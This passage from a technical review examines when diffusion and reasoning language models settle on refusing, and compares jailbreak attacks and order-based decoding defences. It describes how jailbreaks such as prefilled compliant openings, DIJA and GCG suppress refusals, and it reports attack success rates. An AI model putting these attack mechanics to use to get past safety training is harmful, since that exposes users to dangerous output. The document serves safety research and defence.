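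Both the request and the first token affect whether a model refuses. The request sets the probability of a refusal, and the first token then becomes part of the context for the rest of the response. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, its first token mostly reflects the effect of the request. If it refuses 60% of the time, the random draw of that token can determine whether it refuses.

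It is less clear what happens to the internal signal after a compliant opening. In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 safe ones. The probe was right more than 98% of the time when it read the activations at the end of the request. After the model had to begin its response with a compliant phrase, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that the model no longer detects the harm.

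The experiment does not establish that, because the probe was trained only on activations from the end of the request. It could also fail because the network represents the same information differently once an answer is under way. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence to the contrary from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal could persist even when an attack had suppressed the refusal signal, so a model may continue to represent a request as harmful after it has stopped acting on that information.

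### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their visible answer, which leaves much more room for a decision to form or change. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and scored compliance from 0 to 1.

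In all four models, answers that shared a chain of thought varied much less than answers that shared only a prompt, so the outcome depended on the chain as well as the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. The first word of that model's visible answer almost entirely reflects what was already settled in its reasoning.

To find out where in the reasoning this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept more and more sentences of a chain and regenerated the rest ten times. They used 32 prompts for which different chains had led to opposite outcomes, so the results do not describe typical requests. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. A second model trained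 on the same larger model's outputs scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences. In these cases, the critical window is at the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the answer.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. This may be because its developers had trained it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. The two models also differ in size, design and general training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

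A decision can also change after the reasoning is complete. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate at each token how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Those tokens are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning, so the model was not choosing between words when the estimate dropped.

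Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling some of these heads brought attack success rates below 10%, which is causal evidence that the harmful answers came from a change in the model's internal state rather than from a badly chosen first word. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

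## First denoising steps and refusal in diffusion models

In left-to-right models, the sampler always chooses the first token first, so experiments on them can't show whether that token matters because of when it was chosen or where it appears. Researchers can vary the two separately in masked diffusion models.

Early denoising steps normally fill early positions, so separating the two has to be done deliberately. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) had the aligned LLaDA write 128 tokens in 32 steps and recorded the positions of the tokens added at each step. The average position rose almost linearly from the first step to the last, in nearly the same way for harmless and harmful requests. Refusals follow this pattern too. Wang and colleagues found that, in both LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction in the first 8% of steps and the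 first 2% to 8% of positions.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) changed the order in which tokens were revealed, to separate the effect of a token's timing from that of its position. They adapted the test that Qi and colleagues had used to measure shallow alignment. The base version of LLaDA wrote harmful answers to 150 requests. The researchers then revealed each answer one token at a time to the base and aligned versions, and at each step measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token.

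The divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon fell, whether the model filled in the answer from left to right, in confidence order or in random order. In random order, an early step can fill in any part of the answer, so position can't explain the pattern. LLaDA-1.5, a version with further preference training, gave the same result.

When tokens are filled in random order, the model predicts the first one from the request alone. At that point the aligned model leans towards a refusal and the base model towards a harmful answer. Once enough harmful text is visible, both continue it in much the same way, so the divergence between them declines. Some of this decline would probably appear on harmless text too, because any two models tend to agree more when the surrounding words leave fewer possibilities. The divergence therefore shows when the two models differ, but measuring how much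 a given step changes the outcome requires an intervention.

### Fixing a phrase before the first step

Wang and colleagues placed the phrase "I'm sorry, I can't help you." among the blanks before the first denoising step and let the model fill in the rest of a 128-token answer. They varied only the phrase's position. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, in percent, by the approximate token at which the phrase began.

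| Model | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 86.26 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 35.14 | 35.46 | 41.85 |
| Dream base | 66.45 | 10.86 | 24.60 | 35.78 | 48.56 | 60.38 |
| LLaDA aligned | 1.29 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Dream aligned | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

A refusal phrase placed at the start of the response removed about nine in ten of the base LLaDA's unsafe answers. It still removed about half when placed three quarters of the way through, at token 96. The phrase was in LLaDA's context from the first denoising step, so it could influence the 95 tokens before it. In a left-to-right model, a refusal at token 96 could not have changed those tokens because they would already have been written.

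The position of the refusal also matters, especially in Dream, where a refusal phrase at token 96 removed only about 9% of the unsafe answers. This may be because Dream relies more on text to the left of a blank, so a refusal near the end has little influence on the words before it.

When Wang and colleagues instead fixed a phrase of compliance, the attack success rate of the aligned LLaDA rose from 1.29% to between 29.71% and 93.93%, depending on the phrase's position. With the same phrase, the base LLaDA's rate stayed close to normal, between 85.94% and 94.57%. This suggests that the fall in the table comes from the refusal and not from the presence of fixed text.

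The effect of position is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. LLaDA's refusals are usually a single sentence, after which the answer can end. A phrase at token 96 rules out such a short answer, because the model has to fill the 95 positions before it. Some of the harm in the right-hand columns may come from this extra length. Answers that mix compliance and refusal are also hard to judge. In one example, the base model starts to comply with a request about recruiting people to a militarist cause, then apologises and declines. Whether such an answer counts as safe depends on how much weight the judge gives its first half.

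Xie and colleagues found instead that phrases in the middle of an answer had more influence on harm than phrases at the start. They fixed phrases at several points in the aligned LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. However, they used one kind of phrase at the start and another further in, so the wording changed along with the position. Wang and colleagues kept the wording constant, which makes their result better evidence on position alone. Xie and colleagues' experiment does show that a compliant opening need not lead to a harmful answer, since LLaDA often returned to a refusal within a few words.

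### Fixing one token at different steps

To measure the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues fixed a single refusal token at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They used 100 requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. Some were plain, and others came with DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models. At the chosen step, the sampler found the leftmost blank where "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction and fixed that word in place. If there was no such blank, it continued as usual.

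In the base models, a token fixed in the first few steps lowered the attack success rate. After step 8, the rate gradually returned to normal. In the aligned models, it was back to normal by about steps 16 to 32.

The fade may exaggerate how quickly a refusal token loses its influence. The sampler could intervene only where a refusal word was already the top prediction. By step 32, a run heading for an unsafe answer may have no such position left, in which case the sampler changes nothing. The late results therefore reflect a weaker influence per token and possibly fewer interventions. The token's position could also differ from one step to the next.

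In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by always putting "Sorry" in the first position. They used requests from WildJailbreak, where harmful requests are disguised, for example as fiction. LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in 64 steps as a single block, so it fixed about two tokens per step. Li and colleagues inserted the word at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The earlier they inserted it, the fewer unsafe answers LLaDA gave. Inserting it early lowered the rate of unsafe answers by about 22.6% more than inserting it midway through.

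They call this denoising-path dependence. The word and its position stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that timing itself matters. It probably matters because of how much text is already in place. By step 32, the model had fixed about half of the answer, which may have included a different first word that "Sorry" then replaced. A late "Sorry" has fewer blanks to influence and more text that contradicts it. Liao and Li saw the same thing in multiple-choice questions, where reopening only the answer achieved much less than also reopening the reasoning.

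The size of the effect is less certain. Fixing "Sorry" as the first token from the start reduced unsafe answers by 24.3%. This is probably a relative figure, because LLaDA's normal rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was only 23.95% in the main tests by Li and colleagues. If so, the rate would fall from about 24% to 18%. That reduction is modest compared with the effect of a whole refusal phrase on the base model, but the requests were also harder, and a model can still comply after a single "Sorry".

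### Refusals that the sampler never fixes

An aligned model sometimes fails to refuse early, even though an early refusal is so effective. Diffusion models make it easier to study why, because researchers can record the predictions that the sampler discards.

Wang and colleagues first drew up a list of refusal tokens for each model. They chose tokens that the aligned version made more probable than the base version did, in the first eight steps and first eight positions of answers to harmful requests. They then dropped tokens that were also common when the model answered programming tasks. With this list, they followed the first 16 positions of each answer and measured three things:

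- The *signal rate* is the share of answers in which a listed token was the top prediction for one of these positions at some step.
- The *commit rate* describes how often the sampler actually fixed such a token.
- *Persistence* is the longest unbroken run of steps, before the position was filled, in which the listed tokens' combined probability stayed above a threshold.

| Answers | Signal rate (%) | Commit rate (%) | Mean persistence (steps) |
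|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98.00 | 4.10 | 7.41 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100.00 | 98.00 | 21.28 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96.00 | 2.00 | 4.86 |
| Dream, safe | 100.00 | 100.00 | 18.77 |

In nearly all the unsafe answers, a refusal token was at some point the model's top prediction for an opening position. The sampler left that position blank, and by the time the sampler filled it, another token had usually become more probable. A different rule for when to commit to tokens might have kept the refusal, which is why some decoders commit to refusals early.

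Li and colleagues observed a related conflict inside LLaDA. They examined the first three steps of its answers to five disguised requests. In one of the network's later layers, "sorry" had a high probability at some positions and "Here", a typical start to a helpful answer, at others.

The high signal rate is the most informative result in the table, but the measure behind it is loose. LLaDA's list includes "but", "information" and "provide", which also appear in many answers that aren't refusals. Comparing against programming tasks would not necessarily remove these words, since they are less common in code. The threshold for persistence is also low, at a combined probability of 0.589% for LLaDA and 0.221% for Dream, so a signal that lasted seven steps could have been quite weak.

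The commit rates are less informative than they seem, because 97.44% of LLaDA's safe answers on StrongREJECT followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and so contain fixed refusal tokens almost by definition. The table also doesn't show that a short-lived signal causes an unsafe answer. A request that the model clearly represents as dangerous would produce both a lasting signal and a safe answer. Testing whether the signal itself affects the answer would require prolonging it without changing the request.

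### Harmful signals that grow later

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for signs of harm rather than refusal. They gave LLaDA harmful requests from JailbreakBench and, for each token in the first block of the answer, measured the cosine similarity between the token's internal activation and a direction associated with harmful content. The similarity was low in the early steps, higher in the middle and highest towards the end.

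A harm score that rises during denoising is compatible with the idea that the first steps settle the outcome. A model can fix a willing opening in its first steps and write the dangerous details much later, so the score would rise after the decision that led to the harm. Part of the rise could also come from blanks turning into text, because an activation at a blank position reflects a guess, while one at a filled position reflects a known word.

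Lee and colleagues then tracked what they call risky tokens, which scored above a threshold based on harmless examples when the sampler fixed them. A fixed token stays the same, but its activation can change as the model fills in the surrounding text. The table shows how many risky tokens still scored above the threshold later.

| Steps after the token was fixed | Successful attacks (%) | Failed attacks (%) |
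|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80 | 64 |
| 96 | 72 | 60 |

Later text therefore seldom neutralises a risky token, as one would expect if early mistakes are hard to undo. A defence that Lee and colleagues tested on Dream also worked less well the later in the answer it was applied. But most risky tokens stayed risky in failed attacks too, and the gap between successful and failed attacks was only 12 to 16 percentage points. Such a token doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, since a refusal that names the dangerous activity might contain several.

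### Does denoising suppress unsafe text?

In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (ICML 2026), He, Chen and colleagues argue that the denoising process itself makes answers safer. They first tested GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a request. It succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests with the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% reported for the left-to-right model Llama-3-8B. They also saw fragments such as "Sure" appear early in denoising, but a refusal often replaced them in later steps.

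The commitment order can't explain the lower success rate, because He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 work strictly from left to right in this test. Repeated prediction might explain it, but so might differences in the two models' training.

To study the process, they define a distance from safety. If S is the set of safe texts, the distance at step *t* is

D_t = 1 − P(the text at step *t* belongs to S)

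Nobody can list every safe text, so He and colleagues estimated the distance by drawing several samples from the model at each step. They counted a sample as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of common refusals. Over 100 requests with the GCG attack, the estimated distance fell as denoising went on. It also fell for the aligned LLaDA and for Dream under four attacks.

They then assume that every step multiplies the distance by some factor α below 1. After *n* steps, this gives

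D_final ≤ D_start × α₁ × α₂ × … × α_n

After 64 steps, less than 4% of the original distance would remain if every factor were 0.95, but about 94% would remain if every factor were 0.999. The formula follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that the process suppresses harm. That evidence has to come from the measured fall in distance, but He and colleagues also report inputs for which the distance stayed high throughout.

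The measured fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 60% of runs. Before the first step, the chance of a refusal is 60%. After ten steps, the chance will be higher in some runs and lower in others, but the average must still be 60% because the runs and their endings are the same. More steps can make each run's outcome clearer, but they can't by themselves raise the average chance of a safe ending.

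Their estimate can fall even without real suppression if it measures the unfinished text at each step. In the first steps, the model guesses each blank with little context, and the guesses may not form a complete refusal phrase. The keyword check starts to find these phrases as the answer becomes more complete. The check also counts an apology followed by dangerous instructions as safe, and a harmless answer without an apology as unsafe. To show real suppression, an experiment would have to compare finished answers from the same model with different numbers of steps, or start the model from the same harmful fragment at different points.

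Since a standard sampler never changes a fixed token, a "Sure" that disappears must have been a provisional prediction. In the unsafe answers that Wang and colleagues studied, predicted refusals instead faded before the sampler fixed them. Early predictions can therefore change in either direction, and the outcome depends on which ones the sampler keeps.

### Testing the predictions about early errors

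The prediction that early errors matter more than late ones has the best support of the four drawn from parsing and puzzles. When Li and colleagues inserted the same word at the same position, inserting it earlier reduced harm more. The single-token test by Wang and colleagues suggests the same, though the reservation about how often its late interventions took place still applies. Neither experiment found a late token with as much influence as an early one.

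The prediction was about denoising steps, but position in the answer also mattered. The theoretical bound on accumulated error does not explain this, because it depends only on when the model predicts each token. The training data may explain it. People who refuse normally do so at the start and then stop, so a refusal at token 96 of a 128-token answer is unusual, and a model has few examples of what should come before it.

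The evidence that correcting the first error removes later ones is less direct. Lê and Fokkens corrected their parser's first wrong choice. In the diffusion experiments, researchers instead inserted a refusal at a chosen point, whatever the model would have written there. This shows that early text strongly influences the rest of the answer, but not that most harmful answers begin with a single early mistake. The risky tokens in failed attacks also suggest that a model can often reach a safe answer without removing its earlier errors.

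These experiments do not test whether order matters more for less accurate models and greedier samplers, because they do not vary the model's accuracy or the randomness of its sampling while keeping everything else the same. The base models responded strongly to a refusal phrase, but their aligned versions were already so safe on plain requests that they had little room to improve.

The last prediction was that confidence ordering would do badly on harmful requests that look harmless. Testing it requires comparing orders, but the five disguised requests that Li and colleagues examined provide limited evidence about the mechanism. In the addition problems, LLaDA gave its wrong digits probabilities close to 1. On the disguised requests, refusal and compliance both had high probabilities at the same time. If this is typical, disguised requests lead to similar probabilities for refusal and compliance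 more often than to a confident mistake, and a small change in the commitment policy could determine whether the model refuses.

### Why attack success rates differ so much

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they seem to describe the same test. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8.63% for the DIJA attack on the unmodified, aligned LLaDA with StrongREJECT requests, while Lee and colleagues report 89.0%. The figures for Dream differ by as much.

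| Source | Requests | Judge | LLaDA (%) | Dream (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 8.63 | 3.83 |
| Lee and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Average of Llama-Guard-4-12B and gpt-oss-20B | 89.0 | 42.5 |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini | 98.65 | 99.23 |

Jeung and colleagues report success rates for DIJA of 82.9% on LLaDA and 84.4% on Dream, so Wang and colleagues' figures are the outliers. The same is true of another attack, ReNeLLM, which succeeded against LLaDA 56.5% of the time in Jeung and colleagues' tests and 0.33% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

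The choice of judge explains part of the difference. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, Li and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3-8B rated 7.75% of LLaDA's answers unsafe, while GPT-4o-mini rated 23.95% unsafe. People who read a sample of 200 answers rated 22.5% of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 can therefore miss about two thirds of the unsafe answers.

But a lenient judge can't account for a tenfold gap, so the answers themselves must have been different. Wang and colleagues had a second moderation model and two people re-judge LLaDA's answers to JailbreakBench requests under DIJA. The rate rose from 8% to between 12% and 14%, still far below the 85.5% that Lee and colleagues report for the same attack and benchmark.

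One likely reason is how the researchers set up the attack. DIJA gives the model a partly written answer with gaps to fill. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, another language model wrote the existing text for each request, so the attack's strength may vary between studies. On StrongREJECT, 84.66% of the safe answers that Wang and colleagues collected under DIJA followed LLaDA's stock refusal pattern, which often comes at the very start of an answer. That would be difficult if the attack had already filled in parts of the opening, so their version may have left the opening for the model to write.

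The sampler settings differ too. Lee and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, in blocks of 32. Li and colleagues used 64 steps and, for LLaDA, a single block of 128. Even without an attack, the same models scored very differently from one study to another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unmodified LLaDA scored 54.66% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 74.68% in Li and colleagues' tests. Dream scored 29.34% and 77.48%, respectively.

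Safety judges can disagree so widely that averaging their ratings is misleading. When Lee and colleagues ran the DIJA attack on Dream with JailbreakBench requests, Llama Guard 4 rated 64.3% of the answers unsafe, while gpt-oss rated 7.3% unsafe. The reported average of 35.8% is far from both. A comparison between two commitment policies is therefore meaningful only when the same study tests both with the same requests, attack, settings and judge.

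## Changing the order of commitments

Researchers have tried to make diffusion models safer by changing the order in which the sampler fixes tokens, using two kinds of rule. Content-blind rules rank positions without using the words the model predicts there. Content-aware rules use those words, for example to fix the tokens of a likely refusal earlier.

A lower attack success rate doesn't by itself make such a rule a principled mitigation. Four tests are useful here:

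- A theory predicts the effect, including the cases in which the rule should fail.
- The effect appears in different models and on different kinds of request.
- The gain comes from the order and not from added knowledge of what is harmful. A sampler with a list of refusal words has such knowledge, and could use it without changing the order at all.
- The cost is known, in accuracy, needless refusals and computing time.

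Right-to-left order in long addition has a theoretical basis, because Kim and No could work it out in advance from the arithmetic. No order with such a basis is known for refusals.

### Adding noise to the ranking

Li and colleagues, who built the defence DiffuGuard, argue that the confidence rule favours harm. On a disguised request, "Here" may be slightly more probable at one position than "sorry" is at another. The sampler then fixes "Here", and the refusal may never get its turn. DiffuGuard adds random noise to the ranking so that the less confident position sometimes goes first. At step *n* of *N*, position *i* gets the score

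r_i = (1 − α_n) × p_i + α_n × R_i

Here p_i is the probability of the token predicted at that position, and R_i is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The weight of the noise falls in a straight line over the steps:

α_n = α₀ × (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

The weight on randomness equals α₀ at the first step and zero at the last, so the last step uses the ordinary confidence rule. Li and colleagues wanted the most randomness in the early steps, which matter most for safety, and the least in the later ones, where it would make the text worse.

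Under this formula, if two positions differ in confidence by *g*, the less confident one goes first with probability ½(1 − (1 − α)*g*/α)² when *g* is smaller than α/(1 − α), and never otherwise. With α = 0.3, the order reverses 39% of the time for a gap of 0.05, less than 2% of the time for a gap of 0.35, and never for a gap above 0.43. Light noise therefore mostly reorders positions with nearly equal confidence. It could help if refusal and compliance are about equally likely, but not if the model is confidently wrong, as LLaDA was on the carry chains.

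The table shows the results on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, together with accuracy on GSM8K. All figures are percentages.

| Order | LLaDA, unsafe | LLaDA, GSM8K | Dream, unsafe | Dream, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 23.95 | 74.68 | 3.30 | 77.48 |
| Random | 20.65 | 63.91 | 2.30 | 70.58 |
| Constant noise, α = 0.3 | 21.00 | 67.55 | 2.30 | 74.60 |
| Fading noise, α₀ = 0.3 | 21.00 | 71.65 | 2.35 | 76.35 |
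| Fading noise, α₀ = 0.6 | 14.55 | 70.74 | 2.00 | 75.36 |
| Fading noise, α₀ = 0.9 | 13.35 | 67.25 | 1.85 | 72.10 |

The first four rows isolate the effect of order, because DiffuGuard's other stage, which reopens suspicious text, was off. The unsafe rates are all multiples of 0.05%, which suggests a set of 2,000 requests. If so, random order cut LLaDA's unsafe answers from 479 to 413, more than chance would usually produce. Dream's fell from 66 to 46, which is weaker evidence of an effect.

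Fully random order improved LLaDA's safety by only 3.30 points and lowered its mathematics accuracy by 10.77 points. Fading noise gave nearly the same safety gain but lowered accuracy by 3.03 points, while constant noise of the same initial strength lowered it by 7.13 points. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the early steps and much of the lost accuracy from the later ones, which fits the evidence that early commitments matter more.

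The last two rows are harder to explain. Random order left 20.65% of LLaDA's answers unsafe, compared with 13.35% for the strongest fading noise, even though random order has at least as much noise at every step. The amount of noise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in safety. Early noise may keep a refusal possible so that the confidence rule can complete it, while late noise breaks it up. Li and colleagues did not test this. They also ran these two settings with the reopening stage on, which makes the comparison less clean than the one above it. That stage probably doesn't account for the difference, because at α₀ = 0.3 it changed nothing on these requests.

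On the same requests, the full defence lowered the unsafe rate of other models too, from 27.40% to 24.65% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 72.75% to 61.55% for MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles images as well as text. More randomness in the order also raised perplexity in all four models.

The gain mostly disappears when the attacker has already written part of the answer. Under the DIJA attack, fading noise lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate only from 98.65% to 98.08%, and even random order lowered it only to 95.96%. This is as expected if early commitments matter, since the attacker has made them before the sampler starts. Dream is an exception. Its unsafe rate under the same attack fell from 99.23% to about 80% with any of these kinds of noise, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

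The main results contradict another apparent success, this one against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts automatically. The ablation shows LLaDA's unsafe rate falling from 39.23% to 16.73% with fading noise alone, but the main results give 16.73% for DiffuGuard with a safety reminder in the prompt and 31.54% without one.

That reminder is a few sentences telling the model to refuse harmful requests politely. On WildJailbreak, it lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate to 16.00% without any change of order. Reordering with α₀ = 0.3 lowered the rate by less than half as much.

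### Why random order might be safer

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise giving refusal words a chance. Noise also gives every other position a chance, including those where the model predicts "Sure", so it favours refusals only if the confidence rule was biased against them. At least three other mechanisms could produce the same figures.

A random sampler usually fills the opening of an answer later than a sampler that uses confidence. It has only a one in eight chance of fixing the first position in the first eight of 64 steps. The choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" is therefore often left until much of the answer exists, which can help or hurt, as the two-part examples showed.

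Random order may also remove a distortion. Li and colleagues list a temperature of 0.5 among their settings, so the sampler draws a candidate token for each blank and then keeps the most probable ones. In the two-part example, this procedure raised the share of harmful answers from 40% to 54%. Keeping one of the two candidates at random would bring the share back to 40%.

By the same reasoning, random order should be *less* safe when the model leans towards refusing. Suppose a model refuses with a safe body 95% of the time and complies with a harmful body 5% of the time. If the sampler draws both parts and keeps the likelier one, the answer is harmful only when both draws are the unlikely ones, which happens 0.25% of the time. If it keeps one of them at random, the answer is harmful 5% of the time. Random order would then make answers safer on requests where the model usually complies, but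 less safe where it usually refuses. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it would not apply if the sampler took the top token, as DiffuGuard's pseudocode does.

Random order may seem safer because it produces worse text, which the judge counts as safe. Li and colleagues instructed their judge model to classify "filler, irrelevant, or deflecting content" as a safe refusal. A garbled answer to a dangerous request is harmless, but it isn't evidence that the model has recovered its ability to refuse. This explanation is a serious possibility for random order, which lost more than ten points on GSM8K, but a less serious one for fading noise, which kept most of the accuracy. Human raters agreed well with the judge, but the answers they checked came from DiffuGuard with the safety reminder, so their ratings don't settle whether changing the order alone has this problem.

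### Six orders compared

A broader comparison shows that random order is not safer in general. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream with six orders, always choosing the most likely token and fixing one token per step in blocks of 64 tokens. The tests used 50 plainly harmful requests, alone and with text an attacker had placed around the blanks. The text after the blanks was a sentence describing the answer as if it were complete, and the text before them was a compliant opening. In a separate privacy test, the model played a database manager and a user asked for someone's private details. The table gives averages over the four models, in percent.

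| Order | Harmful, request alone | Harmful, text after | Harmful, text before and after | Private details leaked, request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 41 | 63 | 53.8 |
| Left to right | 2 | 40 | 90 | 51.2 |
| Right to left | 0 | 54 | 69 | 23.0 |
| Entropy | 2 | 41 | 81 | 42.0 |
| Confidence | 2 | 37 | 75 | 42.0 |
| Margin | 2 | 35 | 76 | 46.4 |

Order made no visible difference when the harmful request stood alone, but it did in DiffuGuard's results on disguised requests. This matches the prediction from the confidence shortcut. The support is weak, though, because every rate for the requests that stood alone was already close to zero, which left almost no harm for a change of order to reduce.

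Early commitments can explain two of the results. Right-to-left order did worst when the attacker's text came after the blanks, because it starts with the words next to that text. Left-to-right order did worst when a compliant opening came first. Random order did best in that setting, but Mo and colleagues attribute its low rate to its text being poorer. The smaller differences in the second column mean little because each figure is based on about 200 answers.

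The privacy test is the clearest counterexample to the idea that noise makes a model safer. Random order leaked private details in 53.8% of cases and the confidence rule in 42.0%. Mo and colleagues suggest that words protecting privacy tend to appear early and with high confidence, so the confidence rule fixes them before other words can take their place. Garbled answers can't explain this gap, because a leak counted only if the answer contained the exact detail, so garbling should have lowered the measured leak rate for random order. Mo and colleagues do attribute the low rate for right-to-left order to garbled answers. When the attacker added text on both sides, the ranking reversed, with random order leaking in 91.3% of cases and the confidence rule in 99.0%.

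DiffuGuard therefore treats high-confidence words as harmful, whereas the privacy test treats them as protective. Both may be right about their own requests, but then a rule that ignores content will make output safer or more harmful depending on which kind of word the model already favors, and the rule has no way to detect which. The theory behind easy-first order doesn't settle whether high confidence signals harm or protection either. It predicts the lost accuracy on GSM8K, and for a well-aligned model it would also predict a loss of safety.

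Other settings can matter more than the order. Mo and colleagues found that block sizes between 16 and 128 changed the rate of harmful answers only slightly. Allowing answers of 1,024 tokens instead of 128 or 256 raised that rate from about 1% to about 14%, even with no text from an attacker.

### Committing early to a refusal

Wang and colleagues developed a content-aware method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which fixes a predicted refusal word before it can fade. Predicted refusal words had faded in most of the unsafe answers they studied. RAEC uses the refusal words they had identified for each model and a list of ten compliance words, such as "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and "Step".

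RAEC watches the first eight positions of the answer during the first eight steps. At each position that is still blank, it does the following:

1. It adds up the probabilities of all the refusal words, which gives the refusal mass, and does the same for the compliance words.
2. It checks that the refusal mass reaches a threshold, 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream.
3. It checks that the refusal mass exceeds the compliance mass by at least 0.001.
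4. It checks that at least one refusal word is among the ten likeliest tokens.
5. If all three conditions have held for three steps in a row, it fixes the likeliest refusal word at that position.

The sampler also fixes its usual tokens in the same step. RAEC can intervene at most twice in an answer. Here is how it might treat one position in LLaDA, with invented probabilities and a refusal word always among the top ten:

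| Step | Likeliest token | Refusal mass | Compliance mass | Conditions met | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The", 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.010 | No | 0 |
| 2 | "The", 0.38 | 0.012 | 0.009 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | "The", 0.41 | 0.020 | 0.011 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | "The", 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.015 | Yes | 3 |

At step 4, RAEC fixes "sorry", although the model assigns "The" more than ten times the probability. The example deliberately uses a weak signal, but the rule allows it. The thresholds are so low that RAEC can override the model's prediction as well as commit it earlier.

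The table shows attack success rates in percent, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests.

| Requests | LLaDA, normal | LLaDA, RAEC | Dream, normal | Dream, RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
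| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The rate fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was LLaDA on StrongREJECT, which gave one more unsafe answer out of 313. Several of the improvements are just as small, because the models' rates were already close to zero. On JailbreakBench, RAEC removed one unsafe answer from LLaDA and two from Dream.

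HarmBench is the most informative set because there was more harm to remove. RAEC cut the rate of harmful output on it by about a fifth in LLaDA and nearly half in Dream. HarmBench was also not used to build the word lists. Wang and colleagues chose the refusal words with the help of StrongREJECT, and the compliance words from unsafe answers to StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, so those two sets are not fully independent tests.

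RAEC also helped against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. LLaDA's rate fell from 48% to 36%. Two people re-judged the JailbreakBench answers under DIJA. One found 14 unsafe answers without RAEC and 7 with it, and the other found 12 and 8. The method therefore generalizes fairly well, though only within two model families.

### Ordering by a target score

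Aigueperse and colleagues tested a more general form of content-aware order. Their sampler gives priority to the words that do most to advance a goal, such as making a product review negative. An external classifier provides a score S for any text, here the probability that the text is negative. At each step, the sampler fills every blank with the model's current top prediction and computes S. It then deletes one predicted word at a time and computes S again. The contribution of the word at position *i* is

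Δ_i = S(whole text) − S(text without word *i*)

The sampler rescales the contributions at each step so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and mixes the result with the model's confidence p_i:

r_i = λ × p_i + (1 − λ) × (rescaled Δ_i)

With λ = 1, this is the confidence rule. With λ = 0.75, a word with a confidence of 0.90 and a contribution of 0.1 scores 0.70, while a word with a confidence of 0.80 and a contribution of 0.9 scores 0.825 and goes first.

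This sampler changes only the order in which tokens are fixed. Each token it fixes is the one the model rates highest for that position at that step, whereas RAEC can replace the model's prediction. The table shows the results for LLaDA on 300 product reviews, with one top-rated token fixed per step. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

| Order | Target score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (λ = 1) | 0.35 | 9.5 |
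| λ = 0.9 | 0.48 | 9.6 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.53 | 10.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 10.6 |
| Contribution only (λ = 0) | 0.70 | 12.5 |
| Random | 0.41 | 13.1 |

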